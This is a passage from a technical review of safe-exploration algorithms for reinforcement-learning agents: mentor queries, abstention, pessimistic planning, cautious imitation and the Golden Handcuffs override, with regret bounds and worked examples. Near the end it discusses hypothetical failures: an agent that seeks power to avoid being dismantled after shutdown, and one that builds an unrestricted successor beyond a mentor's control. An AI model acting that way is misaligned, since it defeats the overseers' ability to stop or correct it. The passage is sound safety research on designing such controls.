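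In World A, suppose the mentor takes the good action a and the agent takes b. Over 1,000 steps, the action-based regret is 1, all of it from the first step. The state-based regret is 999, because after that step even the mentor could not earn anything in the agent's place. Guarantees measured from the states the agent reaches leave out these 999 points.

To limit the state-based part, Plaut and colleagues reinterpret the payoff as the probability that the next state belongs to some chosen set of states. The algorithm doesn't use payoffs, so its guarantee applies to every such set at once. So at any step, the agent's probability of being in a given set, such as the set of all traps, differs from the mentor's by at most R. The agent therefore loses at most R points per step through bad states, and at most T × R over T steps. If R stayed at 0.1 for every horizon, the agent could lose a tenth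 of all reward, so the sum of the risks has to approach 0 as the horizon grows here too.

### What the exponent means in practice

In the final theorem, both the regret and the number of queries grow at most as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

apart from logarithms and factors that depend on the problem. The table leaves out those factors.

| Dimensions n | Exponent | Value at a million steps | Share of all steps | Steps until the share falls to 1% |
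|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 32,000 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 5/6 | 100,000 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 5 | 11/12 | 316,000 | 32% | 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 21/22 | 534,000 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

Over a million steps in ten dimensions, the agent may ask for help on about half of them and still lose about half the reward. A camera image has thousands of dimensions, although a good description of the scene may need far fewer.

The missing factors weaken the bounds further. The regret bound also contains L × (d log T + 1/σ), which is about 15 at a million steps even if L, d and σ are all 1. If the unknown constant is also 1, the bound is 470,000 points in one dimension and more than a million in two, where it gives no information. The query bound contains the spread of the visited states raised to the power n, so doubling the spread in ten dimensions multiplies that term by 1,024.

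The added risk of catastrophe follows a different rate, T^(−1/(2n+2)). At a million steps, this is about 0.03 for one dimension and 0.53 for ten. The newer algorithm thus makes fewer queries than the original but adds more risk. In one dimension, the original needs about 100,000 queries for a risk of 0.01.

The dependence on n comes from the number of queries needed to cover the space. If an answer is good for a distance of about 0.1, ten answers cover a line of length 1, but a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 needs on the order of ten billion. This problem is common in spaces with many dimensions and has little to do with traps. Plaut and colleagues point out that Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same exponent in 2012 for infinite-state problems in which every error is recoverable. They also suggest giving the agent a set of recorded examples at the start, so it doesn't have to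 cover the whole space with queries.

### How much depends on the mentor and the distance measure

The guarantee is only as good as the mentor. A mentor with a 0.1 per cent risk at every step has a 0.00005 chance of surviving 10,000 steps, so even the most reckless agent's regret is at most 0.00005. Plaut and colleagues respond that high-stakes uses should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if none exists it may be better to avoid the application. The agent also isn't guaranteed to do better than a safe but mediocre mentor, whereas Kosoy's agent can approach the best possible reward with such a mentor.

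The agent must also be able to measure how far its state is from earlier ones. These distances must be exact, but the agent does not need to know L or the full state descriptions behind them. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody knows how to build.

An experiment with a video game shows how a simple substitute can fail. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), researchers trained an agent on CoinRun with the coin always at the far right wall, then tested it with the coin elsewhere. The agent asked an expert for help when it was uncertain which action to take. Asking always improved its results, even when it asked very rarely. But it asked mostly at the far wall, where the coin used to be, and hardly ever when it came across the coin in the middle of the level, which was the real change.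 An agent that recognises trouble this late would often fall into a trap before asking for help.

Small distances must also mean small differences in the quality of advice. Plaut and colleagues consider a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which normally carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a description that recorded only the size would violate local generalization, and they argue that a better description would place the two cases far apart. That is a fair answer in principle, but building such a description requires knowing about the jump. Without local generalization the task is impossible, even with smoothed inputs and a finite VC dimension. If any departure from the mentor's action is fatal, the agent must avoid every error, and it cannot do so with a sublinear number of queries.

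The MDP version of the assumption is much stronger than the original. It requires that borrowed advice lead to nearly the same probabilities for every set of next states, whether or not those states are dangerous. Suppose a car brakes for obstacles closer than 30 metres. Near 30 metres, braking and driving on may be equally safe, so the original assumption is plausible. But if the car's action determines its speed exactly, the two choices always lead to different states. For two distances on either side of 30 metres, the difference in probabilities is then 1, however close the distances are. No finite L satisfies the condition unless random disturbances make the results vary or the possible states have gaps between them.

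Smoothing has its own drawback in an MDP with traps. An agent in an absorbing state stays there with probability 1, so the baseline distribution must give that state a probability of at least σ. There can be at most 1/σ such states, and 1/σ is a factor in the regret bound. An environment with 1,000 absorbing traps therefore needs a σ of 0.001 or less. The version based on the Littlestone dimension avoids this restriction but excludes even simple braking rules.

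Both papers consist of proofs, and Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. One obstacle is that the agent has to construct and store the finite set of policies. For a VC dimension of 3 and a million steps, the paper's upper bound on the size of this set is about 7 × 10²² policies. The agent must also observe its state completely.

### Abstaining when no mentor is available

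The mentor has to be available at every step, because the agent cannot postpone a dangerous decision until someone answers. Liaw and Plaut add that giving each AI system a human supervisor may become impractical as the number of systems grows. Their follow-up, a 2026 conference paper, replaces the mentor with an option to do nothing.

The agent has a policy that works well in familiar situations. For each input, it either follows this policy or abstains. Abstaining gives zero reward and no information. The reward for following the policy is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative, and it changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. The inputs are independent draws from one distribution. The origin represents the most familiar input, where the policy is known to be beneficial, so distance from the origin measures unfamiliarity.

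Liaw and Plaut prove that caution is necessary, because an agent that always follows its policy at the first step can have infinite expected regret if very distant inputs are common enough to make the average distance infinite. They also prove that caution does not always work. Suppose a run has 1,000 steps, every input is at distance 1,000, and L = 1. If the policy is as bad at that distance as the assumptions allow, following it once loses 999 points, but if it is good, abstaining at every step misses out on 1,000 points. As in Worlds A and B, the agent cannot tell which is true without following the policy.

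Their algorithm trusts a region of radius ln T around the origin, or about 14 for a million steps, and always abstains outside it. It divides the region into small cubes and follows the policy in each cube until the data show that the average reward there is clearly negative. The agent is therefore optimistic where an error would be tolerable and pessimistic where it might not be, much as Kosoy proposed for quasi-traps.

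Regret is sublinear for any fixed distribution of inputs. One part grows as T^((n+1)/(n+2)), up to logarithms, so high dimension is again a problem because it makes this growth nearly linear. The other part is the reward the agent may give up by abstaining outside the region, and it can shrink very slowly relative to T. If the probability of an input beyond distance r is 1/r, the agent abstains for this reason on 7 per cent of steps when T is a million and on 3.6 per cent when T is a trillion. The paper's simulations do not include other risk-sensitive algorithms, because their assumptions differ too much for a direct comparison.

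No error in this model is a trap in the full sense, because the agent can keep earning points afterwards. A loss of a million points ruins a run of a million steps but is negligible over a trillion. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge this and suggest MDPs with inescapable states as an alternative model for future work.

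## Pessimistic agents with mentors: Mentee and Golden Handcuffs

The algorithms of Plaut and colleagues need a measure of how much the present situation differs from earlier ones. In the most general environments, where no history ever repeats, there may be no useful measure. Michael Cohen and various co-authors have designed several agents for such environments, each with a mentor and a prior over a very large set of possibilities. One agent, Mentee, uses its mentor only to explore. The others are also pessimistic, meaning they treat an action with uncertain consequences as if it might end in disaster.

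### Mentee

Cohen and colleagues proposed Mentee in the same paper as their theorem that asymptotically optimal agents end up destroyed or incapacitated. When Mentee is not exploring, it follows the policy with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs, as AIXI does. When it explores, the mentor chooses the action. Cohen and colleagues prefer this to having a mentor watch the agent and veto dangerous actions, because a person may fail to recognise a complicated disaster in the making but is unlikely to carry out all the steps that lead to it.

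Mentee defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more. For every whole number m, it estimates how many bits of information it would gain if the mentor acted for m steps, starting now or at any of the previous m − 1 steps. It multiplies each estimate by η/m, where η is a constant the designer chooses, and caps the result at 1. The probability of deferring is the sum of these results, each weighted by 1/(m²(m + 1)). The weights add up to 1, so the sum is a valid probability. With η = 0.1, for example, an expected gain of 2 bits from a single step adds 0.5 × 0.2, or 10 percentage points, to the probability of deferring.

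The information can concern the environment or the mentor's habits. If Mentee's prior includes the true environment and the mentor's true policy, and its effective horizon stays bounded, two results hold with probability 1:

- The probability of deferring goes to zero.
- Mentee's expected future reward becomes at least as high as the mentor's would be from the same position.

Deferral fades for the same reason as Inq's exploration. Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn. Once it has little left to learn from the mentor, it can predict the reward the mentor's policy would earn, and it can also predict the results of its own policy because it observes them all the time. If the mentor's policy were better, Mentee would switch to it.

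### The gridworld experiment

Cohen and colleagues tested an approximate version of Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid. Each cell contained a trap with probability 0.2, and an agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. Dispensers at least five moves from the start gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random.

Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and the mentor itself. The other learning agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 6.7 per cent of steps (± 2.5 percentage points). It lost some reward because its rate of deferral fell slowly, and because its simplified planning made it slow to return to a dispenser after the mentor led it away.

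The result shows that a poor mentor can be enough, but the experiment is an easy test of safety. Each agent treated an unseen cell as equally likely to be empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. With a one-in-four chance of losing 30 points at every step, even an agent that only maximised expected reward would have had good reason to stay out of unseen cells. The comparison did not include such an agent, so it does not show how much of Mentee's success came from the mentor rather than from ordinary caution.

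### Why only the exploration is safe

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mentee has no overall guarantee of safety. It may generalise badly and enter a trap while trying to earn reward. The theorem about reward does not rule this out, because it compares Mentee with a mentor who takes over from Mentee's current situation, and a mentor who took over inside a trap would do no better.

Worlds A and B show how this can happen at the first step. Suppose Mentee gives each world a probability of one half, and considers it equally likely that the mentor always picks a or always picks b. One deferral would reveal both the world and the mentor's policy, a gain of 2 bits. Yet with η = 0.1, Mentee defers with a probability of only 11 per cent. Otherwise it chooses for itself between two actions that look equally good. A larger η raises the probability of deferring, but under the formula it can never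 exceed about 64 per cent at the first step.

Kosoy's delegative agent avoids this error because each of its hypotheses links an environment to what the mentor would do there. Mentee treats the environment and the mentor's habits as independent, so if it sees the mentor avoid an action a thousand times, it learns that the mentor avoids the action but nothing about whether the action is dangerous.

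### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, made the agent's own plans cautious as well. Their agent takes its world models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95 per cent. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward across these models.

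To decide whether to defer to the mentor, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and calculates the value the mentor would achieve in that world. It defers if this exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, or if its own worst-case value is zero. As with Mentee, the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and it defers less and less often.

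The safety result applies to any event E that has not yet happened. Cohen and Hutter consider an imaginary world that is identical to the real one until E happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. Before E, the agent observes the same things in both worlds, so the ratio of their probabilities stays constant. If β is close enough to 1, the imaginary world stays among the models the agent plans for, and causing E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore does something else or defers to the mentor, even if nobody has told it what E is or that E is bad.

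If the agent initially assigns the imaginary world probability w, the risk that it ever causes E before the mentor does is at most (1 − β)/w. With w equal to one in a million, keeping this bound at 1 per cent requires β = 0.99999999. The agent must then plan for the worst of a vast number of models, which is one reason people can run it only with very simple sets of models.

A pessimistic agent can do better than its mentor rather than just copy it. In one example, the agent earns a full point whenever it chooses heads but only half a point for tails, and its mentor decides by tossing a fair coin. However pessimistic the agent is, it ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

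The example also shows a gap in the guarantee. Let E be the event that an observer becomes 99 per cent sure that the choices are not coming from a fair coin. If the mentor always chose, E would probably never happen, but with the pessimistic agent it is certain to happen eventually. A sufficiently pessimistic agent almost never causes E for the first time, so the mentor usually makes the deciding choice, after the agent's choices have brought the observer close to 99 per cent certainty.

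### Copying a demonstrator cautiously

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) applies pessimism to an agent that has no reward and only imitates a person. The imitator keeps several plausible models of the person and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. If one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and another gives 0.8 and 0.2, the imitator takes the first action with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.2. With the remaining probability of 0.3, it asks the person to choose. Events that would be very unlikely if the person always acted remain unlikely under the imitator, and the paper derives a bound on their probability.

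In a small simulation, the imitator learned to recommend restaurants for three clients of a travel agency, who would leave if the recommendations stopped matching their tastes. It had about half a million models of the person it was copying. Over 20 runs it asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, or on roughly 4 per cent of its recommendations, and no client left.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) uses such an imitator to restrain a reward-maximising agent. A common method penalises the agent for departing from a trusted policy, but often the designer has only a learned imitation of that policy. An ordinary imitation gives some probability to actions that the person being imitated would never take, because it is uncertain. With a pessimistic imitator, the rule becomes "Don't do anything I might never do".

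### How Golden Handcuffs works

Golden Handcuffs, an agent Ebtekar and Cohen proposed in 2026, combines an AIXI-like planner with one or more mentors. Rewards in the real environment lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also includes worlds in which the reward can fall to −L, where L is a large number the designer chooses. The possibility of such a low reward makes the agent cautious once it has come to expect high rewards, because it has a lot to lose and little to gain.

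Suppose L = 1,000 and the agent earns half a point per step. A new scheme would earn one point per step, but has a probability p of leading to −1,000 per step forever. Its expected reward per step is 1 − 1,001p, so the planner tries the scheme only if p is below about 1 in 2,000.

At each step, one of three things happens:

1. If the highest value that the planner can expect is −1 or less, a mentor takes over. Values are on the same scale as the reward per step, so this can happen only when the agent gives a noticeable probability to very negative rewards.
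2. Otherwise, with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, a randomly chosen mentor begins a roll-out, which means that it acts for a fixed number of steps.
3. In all other cases, the planner acts. It plans as if no mentor would ever take over.

A roll-out that starts at step t lasts ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps. The schedule makes the agent depend heavily on its mentors at first. The table gives approximate figures for γ = 0.99 and leaves out the cases where a mentor takes over for safety.

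| Step t | Chance that a roll-out starts | Length of a roll-out | Share of steps under a mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1% | 230 | 70% |
| 1 billion | 0.1% | 345 | 26% |
| 1 trillion | 0.01% | 460 | 4% |
| 10¹⁵ | 0.001% | 576 | 0.6% |

### The regret bound

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's regret against its best mentor is at most of order T^(2/3) over T steps, up to a logarithmic factor. They define regret by taking any shortfall, at each step, between the agent's expected future reward and that of whichever mentor would do best from there, then summing the squares of these shortfalls. By a standard inequality, the sum of the shortfalls themselves is at most of order T^(5/6). Over a trillion steps, that is about 1 per cent of the maximum, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

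Like other forms of regret that forgive earlier errors, this one starts the comparison from the agent's own history, so the bound can hold even if the agent has already fallen into a trap. Protection against traps comes from a separate safety theorem.

The agent learns from its mentors through random roll-outs. By following each mentor from time to time, it learns to predict what that mentor would earn. A mentor it rarely chooses is harder to learn about. With ten equally likely mentors, part of the bound is 100 times larger than with one.

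### Novelty as description length

The safety theorem needs a definition of novelty that works even though every history is new. Ebtekar and Cohen measure a moment's novelty by the length of a program that reads the agent's history as it unfolds and halts at that moment, with shorter programs meaning greater novelty. "Halt when the robot first enters a lift" is a short program, so that moment counts as very novel. "Halt when it enters a lift for the five-hundredth time" needs a few more bits to specify the number, so that moment counts as less novel. If nothing distinguishes a moment, the program may have to specify the step number, which takes about 40 bits for a typical step around one trillion.

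Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises an event E. The theorem implies that if

L ≥ 2^(K + C),

where C is a constant that does not depend on E, the planner never causes E until a mentor has done so. The proof runs as follows:

1. The agent's prior includes a world that behaves normally until E happens and then gives −L for ever. Compared with the normal worlds, its weight is at least about 2^(−K), apart from a constant factor.
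2. Until E happens, this world predicts the same observations as the normal ones, so no evidence counts against it. (The dogmatic prior resists correction in the same way.)
3. Suppose an action would cause E for the first time, and let p be the probability that −L then follows for ever. The action is worth at most (1 − p) × 1 − p × L, which equals 1 − (L + 1)p.
4. This is −1 or less if p is at least 2/(L + 1), which is the case when L is large enough.
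5. The planner acts only when its best action is worth more than −1, and it always takes the best action. It therefore never takes the action that causes E.

The theorem also applies if a mentor causes E. The agent then assigns a noticeable probability to receiving −L, so a mentor immediately takes charge and can repair the damage or shut the agent down. If nothing bad follows, the agent assigns less and less probability to worlds where E leads to disaster, and E gradually becomes acceptable. If L is 1,000 times the required minimum, the theorem rules out the planner causing E until E has happened 36 times.

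If a short program can describe each mentor's policy, E can also be "an action that no mentor would ever take". The planner then never takes such an action. Ebtekar and Cohen note that this mirrors the central result of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. No short program describes a human mentor, so this version would need an enormous L for human mentors.

The guarantee holds with certainty, instead of with high probability like Cohen and Hutter's. It also covers events that take a very long time to recognise, whereas their 2020 agent guards only against events that a program can recognise within a fixed computing time.

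### What a large penalty costs

Each extra bit in the description of an event doubles the L that the agent needs. To rule out an event that takes 100 bits to describe, L must be at least a constant times 2¹⁰⁰, which is more than 10³⁰. 100 bits is only about twelve characters of program text, and a program that recognises an injured pedestrian from a robot's sensor data would probably be far longer.

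A larger L also makes mentors take over more often. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected number of steps on which this happens for safety reasons is at most

(L/(1 − γ)) × ln(1/w),

where w is the prior probability of the true environment. The number is finite because the agent can be wrong only so often. To reach the threshold of −1, it must give a probability of at least about 1/L to negative rewards that never come, and each such error shifts its beliefs towards the truth.

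The next table assumes γ = 0.99, a single mentor and a true environment that takes 100 bits to describe, and sets the unknown constant 2^C to 1. In the last column, the regret bound is informative only when it is below T, the largest possible sum of squared shortfalls.

| Bits needed to describe the event | Penalty L | Safety deferrals, at most | Steps before the regret bound is informative |
|---|---|---|---|
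| 10 | about 1,000 | 7 million | 10²⁵ |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 7 trillion | 10⁶¹ |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ | 10³⁴ | 10¹⁸⁸ |

These are upper bounds, so the agent might do much better. For the deferrals, however, the safety theorem itself shows that it cannot do better by much. In its general form, the theorem says that the planner can cause an event for the nth time only if

n × (log₂(n + 1))² > L/2^(K + C).

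Now let the event be "the agent takes an action", which happens at every step, so n is the step number. Suppose a program needs ten bits to recognise this event. If L is just large enough to rule out 100-bit events, the right-hand side is 2⁹⁰, and the planner may not act at all before about step 2 × 10²³. At a million decisions per second, the mentors would be in charge for more than six billion years.

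The wait is this long because, with a penalty of 10³⁰, the agent must be almost perfectly sure that no disaster is about to begin, and a learner with a broad prior needs an enormous number of uneventful steps to become that sure. A practical version would have to use a modest L, which protects against only the simplest events, or a prior that already contains a lot of knowledge about which events are harmless. Ebtekar and Cohen leave it to experiments to determine whether an acceptable balance exists.

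### Replacing the ideal predictor

The agent is also incomputable, because its prior covers every environment that a program can simulate. Ebtekar and Cohen note that Cohen and Hutter showed how to restrict the models to fast programs, but that the resulting algorithm is still very slow. They see more hope in neural networks, which may approximate the same kind of prediction.

Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, studied how replacing the ideal predictor with a learned one affects the decision to defer, in a simplified setting with a fixed number of steps. If the predictor's probabilities are wrong by at most b for every policy the agent might follow, its estimate of the best achievable value can be wrong by up to (L + 1)b. If the designer raises the threshold from −1 to −1 + (L + 1)b, the agent defers whenever the ideal agent would.

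With L = 1,000 and b = 0.001, the new threshold is just above zero. With b = 0.002, it is above 1, the highest possible value, so the agent always defers. For L = 2¹⁰⁰, the error would have to be below about 10⁻³⁰ for the planner ever to act.

A predictor with a small average error in training can still have a large error in dangerous situations, because these are likely to be rare in training. If a situation comes up in one training run in 10,000, the predictor's error there, measured the same way as in training, can be 10,000 times the average.

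Suwandi also shows that correct deferrals do not by themselves make an agent safe. In one example, two worlds are equally likely, and action 0 succeeds only in the first while action 1 succeeds only in the second. The ideal planner is indifferent and takes action 0 by convention, but a learned predictor with a tiny bias towards action 1 makes the agent take action 1. Neither agent has a reason to defer, yet in the first world the ideal agent always succeeds and the learned one always fails. This does not contradict the theorem about Golden Handcuffs, which assumes the ideal predictor. An approximate version would also need a guarantee for the actions that the planner takes between deferrals, which Suwandi leaves as an open problem.

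### Useful novelty, imperfect mentors and successors

The planner avoids every simple event that no mentor has caused, whether the event is good or bad. Ebtekar and Cohen give the example of a result that requires superhuman skill, which the agent may not achieve if its mentors cannot. In the coin example, a mentor who flips a fair coin will almost never produce a hundred heads in a row. That event is easy to describe, so with a large enough L the planner must choose tails before it completes such a run, even though heads always pays more. More adventurous mentors would let the agent do more, if someone could first establish that they were safe.

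The mentors must also avoid disasters in situations that they did not create. A mentor takes over in the middle of whatever the planner was doing, and a policy that is safe from the start of a task may not be safe from there. A surgeon who would never have made a particular incision may not know how to finish the operation. The problem can arise even with a competent mentor, as in the coin example, where the mentor's ordinary choice completes an event that the agent has prepared.

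Ebtekar and Cohen compare their override with proposals for an AI system that people can switch off with a button. One proposal makes the system plan as if nobody would ever press the button, so that it has no reason to protect or disable the button. The system might still learn that people dismantle machines after switching them off, and try to gain power to prevent this. Golden Handcuffs similarly plans as if no mentor would ever take over. Ebtekar and Cohen expect Golden Handcuffs to be more robust because its own predictions trigger the override, so nobody has to notice the problem and reach the button in time.

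However, the override does not apply to other agents. The planner might build a successor without the restriction, and a mentor could then be unable to stop the successor by taking control of the original. The safety theorem rules out the planner being the first to do this only if L is large enough for the length of a program that can recognise such a successor.
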